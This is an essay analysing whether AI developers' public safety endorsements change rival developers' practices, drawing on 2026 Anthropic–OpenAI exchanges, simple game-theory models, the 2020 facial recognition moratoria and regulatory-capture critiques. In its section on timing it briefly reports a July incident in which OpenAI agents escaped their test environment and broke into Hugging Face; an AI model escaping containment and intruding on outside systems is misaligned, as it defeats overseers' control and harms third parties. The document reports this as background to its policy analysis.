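# Do AI developers' public safety endorsements change what rival developers do?

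## What an endorsement is and what would count as a change in rivals' behaviour

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, close to an employee's. Within hours, Sam Altman, who runs the rival developer OpenAI, wrote that his company would do the same (NDTV, 2026).

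The exchange doesn't establish that Amodei changed OpenAI's behaviour, though OpenAI appeared to follow Anthropic's example. Altman's post was only a promise, and it came at the end of a summer in which both companies faced pressure to do something similar. To know whether Amodei had an effect, we would need to know what OpenAI did afterwards and what it would have done if he had kept quiet.

An endorsement is a developer's public statement that a safety norm or practice is right, with or without a promise to follow it. Developers make such statements in essays, social media posts, published policies and testimony to legislators. These statements matter partly because the law requires so little. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), American AI companies have hardly any legal duty to disclose when their systems escape control, and California's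 reporting law applies only above a high threshold. A practice that no law requires can spread only from one company to another.

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders expected to reduce the risk from the whole industry's models as well as their own, partly because other companies would match their practices. If rivals do not follow Anthropic's example, that part of the case for building the company fails.

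### Praising, promising, doing, and asking for a law

Public discussion tends to conflate four things a developer can do: praise a norm, promise to follow it (a commitment), follow it, and ask government to require it of everyone.

The replies to Amodei's essay show the difference between praising a proposal and promising to act on it. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described as backing the argument without outlining any policy. Altman's reply added a promise. Keeping a promise is a separate step, and by November safety researchers were telling Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the access OpenAI had arranged fell well short of what Altman had promised. Amodei also called on governments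 to make other leading companies match Anthropic's step. OpenAI had made a broader request three days earlier, when it said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, as reported in CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*.

Some of these acts demand more of a developer than others. Praise demands almost nothing and leaves the developer's plans open. A promise gives outsiders something to check later conduct against. Keeping the promise takes money and staff time, means giving up some secrecy, and may delay a product. A call for legislation may demand nothing of the developer unless it succeeds. If it does, the law binds rivals too, which removes the disadvantage of going first. A company that helps to write the law can also write it to suit itself.

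A developer can do any one of these things without the others. It can admit evaluators quietly, or lobby for a law while declining to act before the law passes. Amodei's essay combined praise, a promise and a call for legislation. He defended the combination in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, arguing that laws take time and that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel. That may be sensible policy, but it makes effects on rivals harder to trace. If a rival admits evaluators while legislators are drafting a requirement, it may be following Anthropic's example or preparing for the law.

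### How far a rival can go

To sort the possible responses, suppose that a developer, Alder, announces that an outside laboratory will test each of its new models for dangerous abilities, and that it won't sell any of them until the laboratory has reported. Birch is a peer, meaning a developer of comparable models.

If Birch's chief executive says that outside testing is the right idea for the industry, Birch has repeated the endorsement without necessarily changing anything else.

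Birch may instead publish a policy under which an outside laboratory tests every model before sale. This counts as adoption, and it gives outsiders a dated document to read. If the policy applies "where practicable", or lets Birch decide which models count as new, Birch has adopted something weaker than Alder's practice, and a tally of companies with testing policies would not show the difference.

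Implementation begins when the laboratory receives a model, runs its tests and publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the tests came before the sale. The definition includes outside confirmation because the public would otherwise have only Birch's word. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised this worry about the September promises in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, saying that independent auditing remains voluntary and under company control until companies make their measures firm and public.

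Then one year the laboratory finds something troubling and asks for five more weeks, just as another developer is about to launch a better model. If Birch waits, it has kept up the practice despite losing customers. Before that point, an observer cannot tell whether Birch is following a binding rule or just a habit that hasn't yet hurt its business.

Anthropic's conduct shows why this last test matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), sets out two competing lists. Amodei's list of sacrifices includes delaying the release of a model called Mythos. A list by the critic Nathan Calvin includes the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. A company can hold to one practice under pressure and loosen another, so it makes little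 sense to give a whole company a single place on the scale. The scale also applies to endorsers, since Alder, for example, may never hire the laboratory.

### The developers and the people they are talking to

Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. WYSO ranks OpenAI and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable current systems. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory. xAI, which some outlets now call SpaceXAI, is Musk's AI company. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is led by Mark Zuckerberg and develops its own models. Microsoft builds AI models and sells products based on them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with all these companies and answer to a different government.

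An endorsement reaches rivals, but rivals are seldom its only audience, and often they are not the main one.

Governments can investigate developers, pass laws and buy their products. By the September exchange, more than 15 American states had opened investigations into OpenAI, WYSO reported. Customers can choose another supplier or write safety terms into a contract. Staff can sign petitions, resign or refuse a job offer. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a July petition for a mechanism to slow development. Investors decide what a company is worth, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had filed confidentially in 2026 to go public. Altman was speaking to investors, among others, when he said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public that year and gave safety as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms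 OpenAI won't go public this year*).

A rival's public reply to an endorsement may be meant entirely for people other than the endorser. When Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, senators, state attorneys general, employees and prospective shareholders could all read the post.

### Why timing alone proves nothing

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours in September. That speed could mean that some had just been persuaded by a rival, but it fits at least as well with their having already been willing to endorse a slowdown.

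OpenAI may already have been ready to act before the essay. According to CNA, it said in July that the world would at some point need to pace the advance of AI, and in August it paused much of its model development for two weeks. In the days before the essay, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, The Business Times reported. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, had also already investigated one of OpenAI's security incidents in a brief, limited review. In his post of 12 September, Altman described pacing as a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

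OpenAI was leaning towards caution before Amodei wrote, but none of these earlier steps was a promise to admit permanent evaluators with employee-like access. The essay could most plausibly have changed the form that caution took and the day Altman announced it. That would be real influence, though smaller than it first appears from the exchange.

Both companies may also have been responding to the same events. Such a common cause is easy to mistake for influence between developers. At least two events could have had this effect. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei named the incident as one of his two reasons for writing. Then on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies,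 resigned from Anthropic and accused the two of "gambling with our lives", in posts that drew more than 150 million views. Two companies facing the same incident and the same public alarm might well have chosen the same remedy independently.

Another common cause came on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, its terms include work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and leave open the possibility of making them law later. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

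From that date, the accord gave any signatory a second possible reason to admit outside evaluators. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's September promise, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, since it may prefer to credit a president over a competitor. Even so, given OpenAI's account, we can't confidently say that Anthropic's example led to the agreements. The accord may itself reflect Anthropic's influence, if Amodei's essay helped to put outside evaluators into it.

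The third possibility is that influence runs the other way, and an endorser may speak because it already expects its peer to move. Mint's *Sam Altman hints at AI pact with Amodei, Elon Musk, Hassabis* reports that on 11 September, the day before the essay, an interviewer asked Altman why he did not sit down with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a joint safety plan. Altman answered that he thought it would happen and declined to "pre-announce private discussions". The public record does not establish whether Amodei knew of such discussions, but if he did, he ran less risk of standing alone than the word "unilateral" implies.

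### What a fair comparison would need

A test of influence needs the date on which the rival decided to act, which is often not the date of its announcement. If Birch signed a contract with evaluators a month before Alder's statement, the statement could not have caused the contract, even if Birch published the contract a month after it.

It also needs a practice that someone can measure in the same way before and after the endorsement. Examples are the number of days outside testers have with a model before its release, the number of outsiders with access to unreleased models, and whether they can publish findings without the company's permission. "Support for safety" is too vague to measure this way.

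Hardest of all, it needs similar developers that the endorsement did not reach. Suppose Birch gave outside testers an average of two days with each model in the year before Alder's announcement and ten days in the year after. The increase is eight days. Now suppose that Cedar, a company of the same kind facing the same incidents and laws, never heard of the announcement and went from two days to seven. Five of Birch's eight extra days would then probably have come anyway, and the estimated effect of the endorsement is the remainder:

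(10 − 2) − (7 − 2) = 3 days.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It relies on the assumption that Birch and Cedar would have changed by the same amount if Alder had said nothing. If Cedar also heard the news and copied Alder, the estimate will be too low.

The AI industry has no clean comparison group like Cedar. Executives at the leading developers read one another's posts within the hour, and there are so few of these companies that one changing its mind can swing any average. Chinese developers hear the same news and differ from American ones in too many other ways to serve as the comparison.

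One partial substitute is to compare practices within the same company. An alarming incident should push a developer to improve several things at once, such as containment, monitoring and incident reporting, while a rival's endorsement should mostly affect the one practice it named. Another is to look for copied details. Altman's post used Amodei's phrase "employee-like access", which is fair evidence that Amodei's essay shaped the wording of OpenAI's promise. If the contracts that followed had reproduced the distinctive terms of Anthropic's arrangement, there would also be evidence of influence on the practice itself.

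### Three views of what endorsements do

One view is that endorsements lead rivals to follow, because a developer that publicly adopts a practice shows that it is feasible and makes recruits, customers and journalists expect it from other developers. Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top". Another view is that endorsements change little, because rivals can easily repeat the words while competition still puts anyone who acts on them at a disadvantage. A third is that endorsements matter only if enforcers (governments, customers, investors or workforces) can penalise developers that break a norm. Karpf (2026) comes close to this view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that regulation rewards some uses of technology and punishes others.

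The disagreement is about how far Birch will go, and why. If endorsements lead rivals to follow, we would expect Birch to hire a laboratory even where no law or customer demands one. If endorsements change little, we would expect Birch to go no further than praise, or a policy loose enough to ignore. If enforcers cause the change, we would expect Birch to hire the laboratory once somebody can punish it for refusing. Alder's announcement would then have mattered mainly because it gave the enforcer a standard to insist on.

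## The view that endorsements draw rivals along

The "race to the top" rests on a belief among Anthropic's leaders that a developer can change its rivals' behavior by going first and staying in business. Amodei gave his fullest account of the strategy in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he described it as pushing "the other players to do the right thing by setting an example".

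The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which companies compete to release products as fast as they can without regard for the risks, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of Amodei's view. Amodei told the podcast that it doesn't matter who wins that race, because everyone loses. He thinks it also doesn't matter who wins a race to the top, so long as the companies all copy one another's good practices.

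### The argument in Amodei's terms

Amodei's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside an AI model. One of Anthropic's first teams, led by co-founder Chris Olah, worked on it, and the company published the results, though the research had no commercial use for three or four years. Other companies then started doing it. Amodei said some were inspired and others worried about looking less responsible than Anthropic. He also asked recruits who had chosen Anthropic because of this research to tell the companies they turned down why they had done so.

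Once rivals have interpretability teams of their own, Anthropic loses its hiring advantage. Amodei accepts this and says the company must then find another good practice that nobody else has adopted. The argument doesn't require rivals to have good motives, so it also applies to a company that sets up a safety team to avoid embarrassment.

Amodei links the same idea to his departure from OpenAI. He told the podcast that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and show that your own vision works. Others can then ignore it, reject it or become more like you. But the new company has to be a place where people want to work and has to keep its position in the market, since few rivals would want to copy a developer that behaved well but went out of business.

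Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy has already drawn rivals along. The policy, released in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework, meaning a published policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from March 2025, Amodei said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them.

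Anthropic (2026) was more measured when it reviewed the policy in February. By its own account, it did better at getting rivals to publish policies than at getting them to agree on when a model is dangerous. It said the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones, and that some companies had built filters against biological weapons much like its own. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. That mostly failed because the tests often could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

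In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called it "a no-brainer" to adopt voluntary safety measures and encourage other companies to follow them. He wrote that other developers had taken up aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he said it was encouraging to see "our peers come around to the same positions we've been advocating for".

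If he is right, the peers had moved some way since the 2024 podcast, when he described Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as "pretty staunchly against" SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Anthropic viewed more favourably. But the June remark is about positions on public policy, not how the companies build or test their models. Amodei also gave another explanation for the shift, writing that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the preceding months, above all because of what Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had revealed about cybersecurity. Rivals could see that evidence for themselves. Anthropic's years of advocacy may still have mattered, since companies that suddenly needed a policy position could adopt one that Anthropic had already developed.

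### Why a rival might follow

Suppose again that Alder announces outside testing of its models and Birch has no such policy. Alder's example could change Birch's decision in four ways.

The simplest is that Alder has already done the drafting. To write a policy from scratch, Birch must decide which dangers to test for, which results should cause alarm and how to respond, and its lawyers and engineers may disagree about each decision. If they start from Alder's policy, they can keep what suits Birch and argue only about the rest. Anthropic intended its own policy to be used this way, and wrote in the May 2025 version that it hoped the policy would "serve as a prototype for other companies". The original version was easy to reuse because it was structured as a series of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter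 safeguards against misuse and theft.

A template makes a policy easier to write but no easier to follow. Birch still has to pay for the tests and wait for the results, so a good template could lead to many more policies without a comparable increase in testing.

Rivals can also follow a developer that weakens its safety framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks since Anthropic published the first. GovAI worried that some of them would treat Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision hoped other companies would make similar changes, expecting them to reduce risk. Both expected Anthropic's example to influence other companies.

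Alder's example can also show Birch that outside testing is affordable. Birch's executives may believe that such testing is right but that it would ruin them. Once Alder has done it for a year, they have evidence instead of a guess. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the January essay, Amodei put their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. That figure would be useful to a rival that had feared a cost of 30%.

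Alder can supply this kind of evidence only by carrying out outside testing, not by praising it, and its experience may put Birch off. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". Some rivals might conclude from this that a company can survive being cautious, and others that caution lets a competitor release first.

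The pressure may instead come from inside Birch. After Alder's announcement, a Birch engineer who wants outside testing can do more than say it would be a good idea. The engineer can ask why a direct competitor does it and Birch does not, and can threaten to leave for that competitor. A customer choosing between two similar models can ask Birch's sales staff the same question. Amodei said on the podcast that when Anthropic published its scaling policy, individuals at other companies responded by "pushing harder to get something similar done".

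He gave no names, and outsiders have few ways to check who won an argument inside a company. The mechanism also depends on staff or customers powerful enough to make Birch listen, which brings it close to the view that only enforcers matter. The difference is that believers in a race to the top think Alder's example not only gives those people a standard to cite but also leads them to want something they had not been asking for.

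### Learning that others are willing

Finally, Alder's announcement may change what Birch expects Alder to do. Suppose the two developers are in what game theorists call an assurance game: each would gladly adopt outside testing if it expected the other to, but neither wants to be the only one whose products are late.

The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety. They are only illustrative.

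| | Birch adopts | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder adopts | 4 each | Alder 0, Birch 3 |
| Alder skips | Alder 3, Birch 0 | 2 each |

Let *p* be the probability, in Birch's judgement, that Alder will adopt. Birch can then work out what to expect from each choice:

Adopting: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Skipping: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Adopting is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means when *p* ≥ 2/3.

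Suppose Birch initially thinks Alder is as likely to adopt as not (*p* = 0.5). Adopting is then worth 2 and skipping 2.5, so Birch skips. Alder then publicly endorses outside testing, and Birch raises its estimate to 0.7. Adopting is now worth 2.8 and skipping 2.7, so Birch adopts. The endorsement has changed only what Birch expects of Alder, not Birch's own values, costs or legal duties.

Amodei said on the podcast that the point was to get the system into "a better equilibrium", a phrase the table also makes precise. An equilibrium is where neither company gains by changing course alone, and the table has two. If both companies adopt, one that drops out falls from 4 to 3, and if both skip, one that adopts alone falls from 2 to 0. Two companies that would both prefer the safer arrangement can therefore stay in the worse one because each doubts that the other will adopt.

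An endorsement's effect depends on how high expectations already were. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 changes what Birch does, but after an equal rise from 0.2 to 0.4, Birch still skips. A statement that rivals ignored one year might change their behavior the next, so a few failures don't show that endorsements never work.

The other ways Alder might influence Birch fit the same game, because each can lower the threshold. If Alder's experience shows that a company can survive adopting alone, so that a lone adopter gets 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to *p* = 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if angry staff and customers cut a lone holdout's payoff from 3 to 2, or if a good template raises the payoff from adopting by half a point whatever the other company does. In any of these cases, Birch would adopt at its original estimate of 0.5.

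In the real industry, a developer like Birch has several rivals, and a single holdout may be enough to take its customers. If Birch needed four other developers to adopt, and thought each was independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all four would adopt would be about 66%, just under the threshold. Birch also has a reason to doubt Alder's word. Even if Alder plans to skip, it does better when Birch adopts (3 rather than 2), so it benefits from convincing Birch that it will adopt, whatever it actually plans.

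The argument also depends on the 4 being larger than the 3, meaning that a company prefers being safe alongside its rival to taking advantage of a rival that is being safe alone. Amodei doubts that this always holds. In the January essay he noted that some other companies had installed classifiers too, but feared they might eventually remove them to save money. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each company does better by not adopting, whatever the other does. In that case Birch would not adopt even if it were certain that Alder would. Amodei wrote that no company could solve such a problem by voluntary action alone, and that defending against biological weapons may ultimately need government. He went further on the danger of AI systems acting against human interests, calling legislation "the only solution" where the worst companies can harm everyone however well the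 best ones behave.

### Three companies in four days

The technology industry's quickest apparent race to the top took place in June 2020 and concerned facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces.

On 8 June 2020, Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He added that IBM opposed using any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance or racial profiling (IBM, 2020). Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called the withdrawal the boldest step yet by a big technology firm against discriminatory use of the software. IBM would keep supporting existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance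 Racial Equality* (2020).

In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using its facial recognition product for a year. Organisations that use the software to find trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

Microsoft followed on Thursday, when its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

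In May 2021, a few weeks before its one-year pause on police use of facial recognition was due to expire, Amazon extended it "until further notice", according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). That month AI Business (2021) described IBM as having dropped its general-purpose facial recognition tools and Microsoft as holding off from police sales until regulations were in place. In June 2024, Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* covered a lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, accused Amazon of selling Rekognition to British police. Amazon maintained that it had kept its promise.

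One company gave up some business and two large competitors restricted theirs within three days, which at first sight is what believers in a race to the top would predict. Smith mentioned the others by name. "I think it's important to see what IBM has done," he said, as quoted in City AM's *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police*.

But Microsoft wasn't selling facial recognition to any American police department at the time. Smith said the pledge was in keeping with past policy, according to The Hill's *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law* (2020). Microsoft did give up possible future sales, which matters, but Amazon was the only one of the two companies whose current business IBM's example could have changed.

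Amazon had another obvious reason to act. In late May a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests against police brutality and racism had spread across the United States. Facial recognition was easy to criticize because experiments had shown that it sometimes had trouble identifying people with darker skin. IBM's letter mentioned Floyd's death, and AI Business credited the protests with all three companies' decisions.

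Amazon's earlier conduct strengthens this objection, because it had already resisted years of pressure and only the protests were new in June 2020. Civil rights groups, shareholders and some of its own employees had asked it to stop selling Rekognition to the police, and Privacy SOS recorded that it had not given way. ACLU (2021) counted more than two years of its own campaigning before the moratorium. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now, a digital rights group, said in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* that the move looked sudden but followed years of pressure from campaigners and investors.

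The protests explain why Amazon acted that month better than they explain why it acted that day, however. They had been going on for about two weeks when IBM wrote its letter on a Monday, and Amazon acted two days later. BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police* reported that, on the same day as the letter, Democrats in Congress introduced a police-reform bill that would have blocked real-time facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras. Without the bill, the two-day gap would be decent evidence of IBM's influence, but the timing fits the bill as well as it fits the letter. Amazon's short statement said that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" and did not mention IBM, though that omission proves little.

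Amazon's terms also differed from IBM's. IBM stopped offering a general-purpose product to all customers, while Amazon kept its product and stopped serving one group of customers for a year. IBM's letter most likely brought forward, by days or perhaps weeks, a decision that the protests had already made probable.

Smith did not think companies could do enough by setting an example. In the same interview he warned against responsible companies leaving the market to those "not prepared to make a stand", and asked Congress to act.

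## The view that endorsements cost little and change little

Sceptics grant that rivals often repeat one another's safety language and sometimes copy one another's policies, but they doubt that this changes much about how companies build and sell models. Some think a developer can sincerely endorse a safety measure and still be unable to afford it. Others think endorsements achieve their intended purpose, which is to burden smaller companies or discourage legislation.

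### How competition can override an endorsement

In the essay *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Steven Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubts that competition will get every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. He calls this the "adoption problem". He accepts that competition sometimes makes models safer, because customers complain when they find that they can't trust a model, and once one company has a fix, its competitors hurry to match it. His example of the adoption problem, which Anthropic often uses itself, is that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler therefore wants minimum standards for everyone alongside the race to the top.

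Meta's delay is weak evidence on whether Anthropic influenced it, since Meta did publish in the end. The delay matters because one careless developer can do harm while the others wait for it to catch up. The careless developer also makes caution more expensive for the rest. A company faces pressure to skip safety steps when competitors skip them and reach the market first, according to Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, a case for a New York AI safety law. If outside testing delays Birch's model by five weeks, Alder's endorsement does not win back the customers Birch loses in the meantime.

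Will Rinehart (2026) argues instead, in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, that the rush to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, meaning the work of getting a model to do what people intend. He is most convincing about faults that customers notice. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will pay more for one that follows instructions. But a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen mostly protects people who never bought the model. Competition can therefore encourage or discourage a safety practice whether or not developers have endorsed it.

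In June 2026, Anthropic raised a related worry about slowing down first, warning in *When AI builds itself* that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

### The same game with one number changed

Suppose the customers a company could win from a cautious rival are so valuable that its payoff from skipping while the rival adopts is 5 instead of 3. The other payoffs in the assurance game stay the same.

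| | Birch adopts | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder adopts | 4 each | Alder 0, Birch 5 |
| Alder skips | Alder 5, Birch 0 | 2 each |

If Alder adopts, Birch gets 4 by adopting and 5 by skipping. If Alder skips, Birch gets 0 by adopting and 2 by skipping. Birch should skip in both cases, and Alder should reason the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which they get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get if both adopted.

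With *p* as before:

Adopting: 4*p*

Skipping: 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*

Skipping is worth 2 − *p* more than adopting, which is at least 1 however confident Birch is. The endorsement that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 changed Birch's decision in the assurance game. In this game, it raises the value of adopting from 2 to 2.8 and the value of skipping from 3.5 to 4.1, so Birch still skips.

The change from one game to the other is gradual. If *t* is the payoff from skipping while the other company adopts, and *p* is the probability Birch gives to Alder adopting, Birch adopts only when *p* ≥ 2/(6 − *t*). Birch must be two-thirds sure of Alder when *t* is 3, 80% sure when it is 3.5, and certain when it is 4. Above 4, Birch won't adopt even if it is certain. A growing market could therefore make endorsements useless by raising *t* above 4, even if the companies remained just as sincere.

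In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation in which everyone might be safer if all the leading developers slowed down, but any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. In that month's petition, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, added that nobody is willing to stop alone.

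These remarks fit both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. They establish that a company that slows down alone does badly, and a lone adopter gets 0 in both games. The games differ in what Birch would do if it were sure that Alder would adopt. Jason Wolfe, another signatory from OpenAI, came closer to addressing this when he wrote that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. If he is right, the payoff from exploiting a cautious rival is high, and reassurance alone won't be enough.

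The companies may be able to sustain adoption if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each adopts as long as the other always has, and skips forever once the other skips. Let *d* be the weight a company gives to its next release compared with this one. Continuing to adopt is then worth 4/(1 − *d*), while skipping is worth 5 now and 2 each time afterwards, or 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Adopting is at least as good when *d* ≥ 1/3, so companies that care even moderately about future releases could keep adopting.

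An endorsement could help by proposing the arrangement. But the arrangement would work only if each company could see when the other cheated and neither expected a single release to settle the contest. The petition's signatories wrote that leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead has less reason to fear retaliation.

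### Endorsements that serve the endorser

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Sacks later objected that Anthropic wanted developers to need the federal government's permission to release models. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues for testing models (Fortune, 2026).

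A rule can burden small companies more than large ones even if it treats them identically. If a law required every developer to spend $20 million a year hosting outside evaluators, Alder, with annual sales of $10 billion, would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them. Elm, a start-up with annual sales of $40 million, would spend half.

If this is what Alder wants, Birch has good reason to agree, because it is also large enough to pay. So if the capture charge is right, we should expect big rivals to join in quickly and ask for a law, as several did in September 2026, rather than ignore an endorsement, and we should expect smaller companies to object.

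At least one developer did object. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that developers could hold certain conversations about safety. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, replied that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind such a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer-protection regulator, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been working with Anthropic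 and Google on safety for several weeks.

The critics also distrust the proposed evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder of METR, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. A rival could reasonably object to assessors with such ties without objecting to outside assessment itself.

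Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules could benefit the whole industry if they had thresholds to protect start-ups, The Decoder reported. A threshold set above Elm's size would spare it the $20 million. The design of a proposed law is therefore better evidence of capture than a large company's support for it. Motive is harder to establish, and Sacks himself allowed in March 2026 that Anthropic's might be ideological, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

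On 13 September, the day after Altman backed Amodei, Sacks proposed a test of sincerity. "Go ahead," he wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that if they didn't slow down, it would show they had only wanted regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

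But even a sincere company would fail this test if it were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. A company seeking regulatory capture would behave the same way. Both would also ask for a law, the first to escape the dilemma and the second to burden its rivals.

Sacks answered that caution is already in developers' commercial interest. They risk heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, he wrote, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Suppose these incentives raise a lone adopter's payoff in the original game from 0 to 2.5. Birch then does better by adopting whether Alder adopts (4 against 3) or skips (2.5 against 2), so it would adopt even without an endorsement. Alder's endorsement can change Birch's decision only if Birch does better by adopting when Alder adopts but not when Alder skips.

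Sacks also described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly with a widening lead, which would make slowing down less dangerous for them. In August, however, Ferguson had called competition among language model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited nearly weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Even if Sacks is right about the duopoly, two companies can still face a prisoner's dilemma.

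#### Promises in place of laws

A developer might instead endorse a practice to avoid legislation. Alder could tell a committee that it already arranges outside testing and that a law would only add paperwork. If so, it would probably make its promises when a bill looks likely to pass, promise less than the bill would require, and weaken those promises once the bill is no longer a threat. It would probably also oppose any attempt to make its own practice compulsory, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would probably welcome one.

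Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, offers some evidence for this suspicion but doesn't make the accusation itself. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it argued that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard had prevented this. It also noted that all three had recently published blueprints for federal legislation, which a company simply trying to prevent legislation would be unlikely to do. The group objected that none of the proposals on offer, including these, would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A company could sincerely support a law without that requirement and still be glad to avoid a stricter one.

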